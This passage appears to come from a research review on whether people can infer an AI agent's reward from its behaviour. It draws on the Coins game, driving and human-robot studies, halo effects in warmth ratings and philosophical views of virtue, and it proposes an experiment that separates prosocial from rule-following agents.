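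Even careful observers may be unable to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, because different rewards can favour the same acts. Huang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on an empty road. The car keeps to its lane at the speed limit no matter how it trades off efficiency against distance from other cars, so a passenger learns nothing about that trade-off.

The same problem arises in Coins. An agent that picks up a coin in the other player's colour gains 1 point and costs the other player 2, so at an SVO angle of θ its immediate reward is:

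cos θ − 2 sin θ

This is negative when tan θ is greater than 1/2, which is the case for angles between about 26.6° and 90°. A coin in the agent's own colour gives a reward of cos θ, which is positive at every angle from 0° up to 90°. The two kinds of coin are worth the following at some sample angles:

| SVO angle | Weight on the other's points, relative to own | Coin in own colour | Coin in other's colour |
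|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20° | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| 30° | 0.58 | 0.87 | −0.13 |
| 45° | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 80° | 5.67 | 0.17 | −1.80 |

An agent at 30° gives the other player's points little more than half the weight of its own, and an agent at 80° gives them almost six times the weight. Both have reason to collect their own coins and leave the other player's alone, so a participant who watched either agent for a minute would have little basis for telling which one it was.

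The threshold depends on what would otherwise happen to the coin. If the other player would have collected it, taking it also means giving up a reward of sin θ, and leaving it becomes the better choice above about 18.4°. In Studies 2 and 3, the coin gives the agent 3 points and takes nothing directly from the other player, so its immediate value is 3 cos θ, which is positive at every angle below 90°. An agent trained with those payoffs would have reason to leave the coin only if the other player was likely to collect it, in which case the threshold is again 18.4°.

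Training agents with a wider range of settings, as McKee and colleagues propose, could test whether people respond to behaviour or to the weight itself. If they respond to behaviour, perceived warmth should rise steeply somewhere around 18° to 27° and then level off, because agents above that range play in much the same way. If they can somehow detect the weight, perceived warmth should keep rising.

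Rewards of different kinds can also lead to the same behaviour. Suppose an agent in Coins learned from the "fair" reward that Chawla and colleagues used, which subtracts 0.75 for every point of difference between the players. When the scores are level, taking a coin in its own colour changes the agent's reward by 0.25 and taking one in the participant's colour changes it by −1.25, so it should leave the participant's coins alone, as a prosocial agent does. But once the agent is three points behind, taking its own coin adds 1.75 and taking the participant's adds 3.25, because the participant's coin closes the gap faster. Participants might therefore find this agent considerate if they fell behind, but they would see it go after their coins if they took the lead.

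### How well people infer a reward

Huang and colleagues tested how well people learn a simulated car's objective by watching it drive. The objective gave fixed weights to five features, including distance from another car and changes in speed. Of 191 people recruited online, 161 passed an attention check. Participants watched examples of the car's driving, then chose, for each of six new traffic situations, which of four paths best matched its style. They also rated their confidence, which counted against them when they were wrong.

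A program chose different examples for different participants, using various models of how people learn. A perfect reasoner, able to check every possible objective against the car's exact path, would have needed only one example. People who saw just that example seemed to do worse than people in a follow-up study who saw eight random ones.

Seeing more examples did not generally help people (r = 0.03), but seeing more varied examples did. In each type of situation the car had two strategies, such as merging ahead of another car or behind it. People who had seen only one strategy tended to assume that the car always used it. When the other strategy was correct, they did worse than people who had seen neither. A score that counted relevant examples as helpful and one-sided examples as harmful correlated with performance at 0.83, though the researchers devised this score after noticing the pattern.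 In another follow-up, examples that were informative and covered every strategy led to better performance than random ones (p = 0.049, before correction for multiple comparisons).

In a round of Coins, a consistently prosocial agent shows the participant many examples of one strategy. Judging by the driving results, more rounds would add little to participants' understanding, and many would conclude that the agent always leaves their coins alone. Coins also adds a difficulty, because participants have to guess whether an agent's reward depends on points, equality, colours or something else, whereas Huang and colleagues assumed that people already know which features the objective might include.

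Researchers can also explain the reward instead of leaving people to infer it. Sanneman and Shah planned a study of such explanations in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021). They reason that people can teach an agent more efficiently if they can see where it has misunderstood what they want. Their later paper, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), compared many kinds of explanation in experiments. When a reward had more features, people understood it less well and found the task more demanding. Telling people the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity. Summarising the reward in more abstract terms worked next best, and also reduced the workload when the reward was complicated.

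On this evidence, people could probably understand an SVO reward if someone described it to them, since it depends on only two quantities. PARTNER's reward would be harder to understand because it has four weighted terms. But people can understand a description without being convinced by it. Participants in the prisoner's dilemma knew what the agent valued, yet seeing its moves still changed their ratings a good deal.

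A newer study, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), tests how well people understand a robot by how well they correct it. Participants moved the robot by hand to correct the reward it had learned for a task. Depending on the condition, they received no guidance, watched the robot act on the reward it had learned so far, or were told which feature of the task it was uncertain how to handle. One outcome was how much their demonstrations improved the robot's reward. This is a stricter test of understanding than a rating, because a person who has misread the robot will probably correct the wrong thing.

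### What the rating items measure

Ratings of "warm" and "well-intentioned" can't show whether people credited an agent with the particular virtue in its name. A participant who gives an agent five out of five for good intentions could be thinking of its empathy or fairness, or could just mean that the agent did them no harm.

In three of the experiments with a prosocial objective, participants judged a specific quality, and in two of these their judgments clearly did not match the objective. Participants in one gave the robot with the fairness reward low ratings for fairness, and those in the other found the selfless car the least considerate. The exception was PARTNER, whose reward was already an estimate of how empathic people would find its replies.

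A good overall impression can also raise people's ratings of qualities they have not really considered, which psychologists call a halo effect. Among the top 1% of Honor of Kings players, the human-gain agents raised ratings of teammates' behaviour by 1.25 points, their help by 1.20, the gaming experience by 1.16 and overall preference by 1.13. The agents may have been better by about the same amount on all four, but players would also have given these ratings if they were simply enjoying themselves more.

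In Coins, participants rated the prosocial agents as warmer but slightly less competent, so the halo effect was not total. It could still have affected the two warmth items. Their combined reliability was 0.93 in Study 1 and 0.85 in Study 3, which implies correlations between them of about 0.87 and 0.74. Participants in Study 1 rated a co-player 12 times, so they may have got into the habit of giving both items the same answer.

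The questionnaire in the prisoner's dilemma study also asked how "expensive" the agent seemed, which provides an unused check for halo effects. A more generous agent has no obvious reason to seem more expensive, so if this rating rose along with alignment, general approval would probably account for part of the rise in warmth too. McKee and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could test this.

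Future questionnaires could ask about each virtue separately and let people answer that a word doesn't apply, as the trust questionnaire about Nao did. People who must pick a number may sometimes rate a quality they don't think a machine can have.

### Two views of virtue

Whether the ratings are correct depends partly on what a virtue is. On one view, a virtue is a stable disposition to act well, so someone who reliably gives when giving is called for is generous, whatever their motive. On another view, the motive also matters. In an example from Immanuel Kant, a shopkeeper charges all his customers the same price because it is good for business. He treats them fairly but does not act from honesty.

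Researchers often seem to assume the first view. Chawla and colleagues use "personality" to mean the consistent behaviour of a trained agent. McKee and colleagues write that AI systems that respond well to people's needs "will not only seem but also be warm and trustworthy". If this view is right, participants who called the steady prosocial agents warm were largely correct, at least about Coins. People who liked the accommodating selfish negotiator were not mistaken either, because whether it negotiates considerately depends on how it behaves, not on its reward.

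The dispositional view still requires more than good behaviour in one game. A generous person is generous in many settings, whereas an agent trained only on Coins has no policy for anything else. The same reward can also produce different behaviour in another game, as it did with the 45° agents in Cleanup. A minute of Coins is therefore far too little evidence for a participant to conclude that an agent is kind in general. This view also casts doubt on people's judgment that the trembling selfish agent was warmer than the steady one, since it did less harm only because random moves interfered with what it had learned to do.

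If virtue requires the right motive, the ratings are much harder to defend. The reward shaped the agent's policy during training, but that doesn't make it the agent's motive. The policy of a prosocial agent in Coins might depend on how much a pickup would hurt the other player, or it might only steer the agent away from coins of one colour. Both policies would earn the same reward as long as picking up that colour always caused the other player a loss. Even a participant who guessed the reward exactly would therefore not know whether the agent had acted out of concern for them. Some philosophers would add that such a simple program has no motives at all, in which case every rating of its intentions is too generous.

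The two warmth items fit these views differently, because "warm" can describe how somebody behaves, while "well-intentioned" is a claim about motive. Their average could therefore be partly right and partly wrong about the same agent.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A modified version of Coins could separate the three explanations. Researchers would train one agent with the prosocial reward at 45° and another with a "rule-following" reward, equal to its own points minus a fine of 2 for each coin it takes in the other player's colour. This second reward does not depend on how the other player fares. In the ordinary game, both agents have reason to collect their own coins and leave the rest.

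The agents would also meet striped coins during training. A striped coin in the agent's own colour gives it 1 point, as usual, but costs the other player 2:

| Coin | Agent's points | Participant's points | Prosocial reward | Rule-following reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's colour | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Participant's colour | 1 | −2 | −0.71 | −1 |
| Agent's colour, striped | 1 | −2 | −0.71 | 1 |

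The prosocial agent should leave the striped coins and the rule-following agent should take them.

Participants would first play with the prosocial agent, the rule-following agent or, for comparison, an ordinary selfish agent, in rounds without striped coins. The researchers would have to check that the prosocial and rule-following agents played alike, including how fast they moved and how close they came to the participant. The prosocial agent might learn to keep out of the way, because it also earns reward when the participant collects coins. The researchers would need to retrain or replace agents that differed noticeably. If the two agents were well matched, they should receive about the same ratings. With ratings as spread out as in the third Coins study, it would take about 250 people per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 points.

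To separate the effect of the agent's behaviour from that of the participants' own gain, the researchers would repay half of the participants for every point they lose to the agent's pickups, and tell them so in advance. The other half would not be repaid. Repayment should make the selfish agent seem much warmer if people respond mainly to their own payoff, but the agent should still seem cold if they respond to what it does. The screen should show a running score, which the original game did not, so that participants know how much they have gained or lost.

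Outside observers would also rate the agents after watching recordings of the same rounds, for a fixed fee so that they had no stake in the outcome. A smaller warmth gap among observers than among players would suggest that having a personal stake affects the ratings, though players also follow the game more closely than observers do.

Next, the researchers would explain the striped coins and ask participants to predict whether the agent will take them. Huang and colleagues used this kind of test for driving. If most people expect both agents to leave the coins, they have credited the rule-following agent with a concern for others that its reward never included. Participants would then play a round with striped coins and rate the agent again.

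Participants would also rate the earlier rounds a second time. Those who had rated only how the agent treated them should give the same rating as before, since nothing about those rounds has changed. Those who had rated its intentions might now decide that the rule-following agent had never meant well, and lower their rating. To test for fairness as well, the researchers could add an agent with the inequity-averse reward and give the participant a three-point head start. That agent should start taking the participant's coins, and the researchers could ask the participant whether it was being unfair or trying to even the score.
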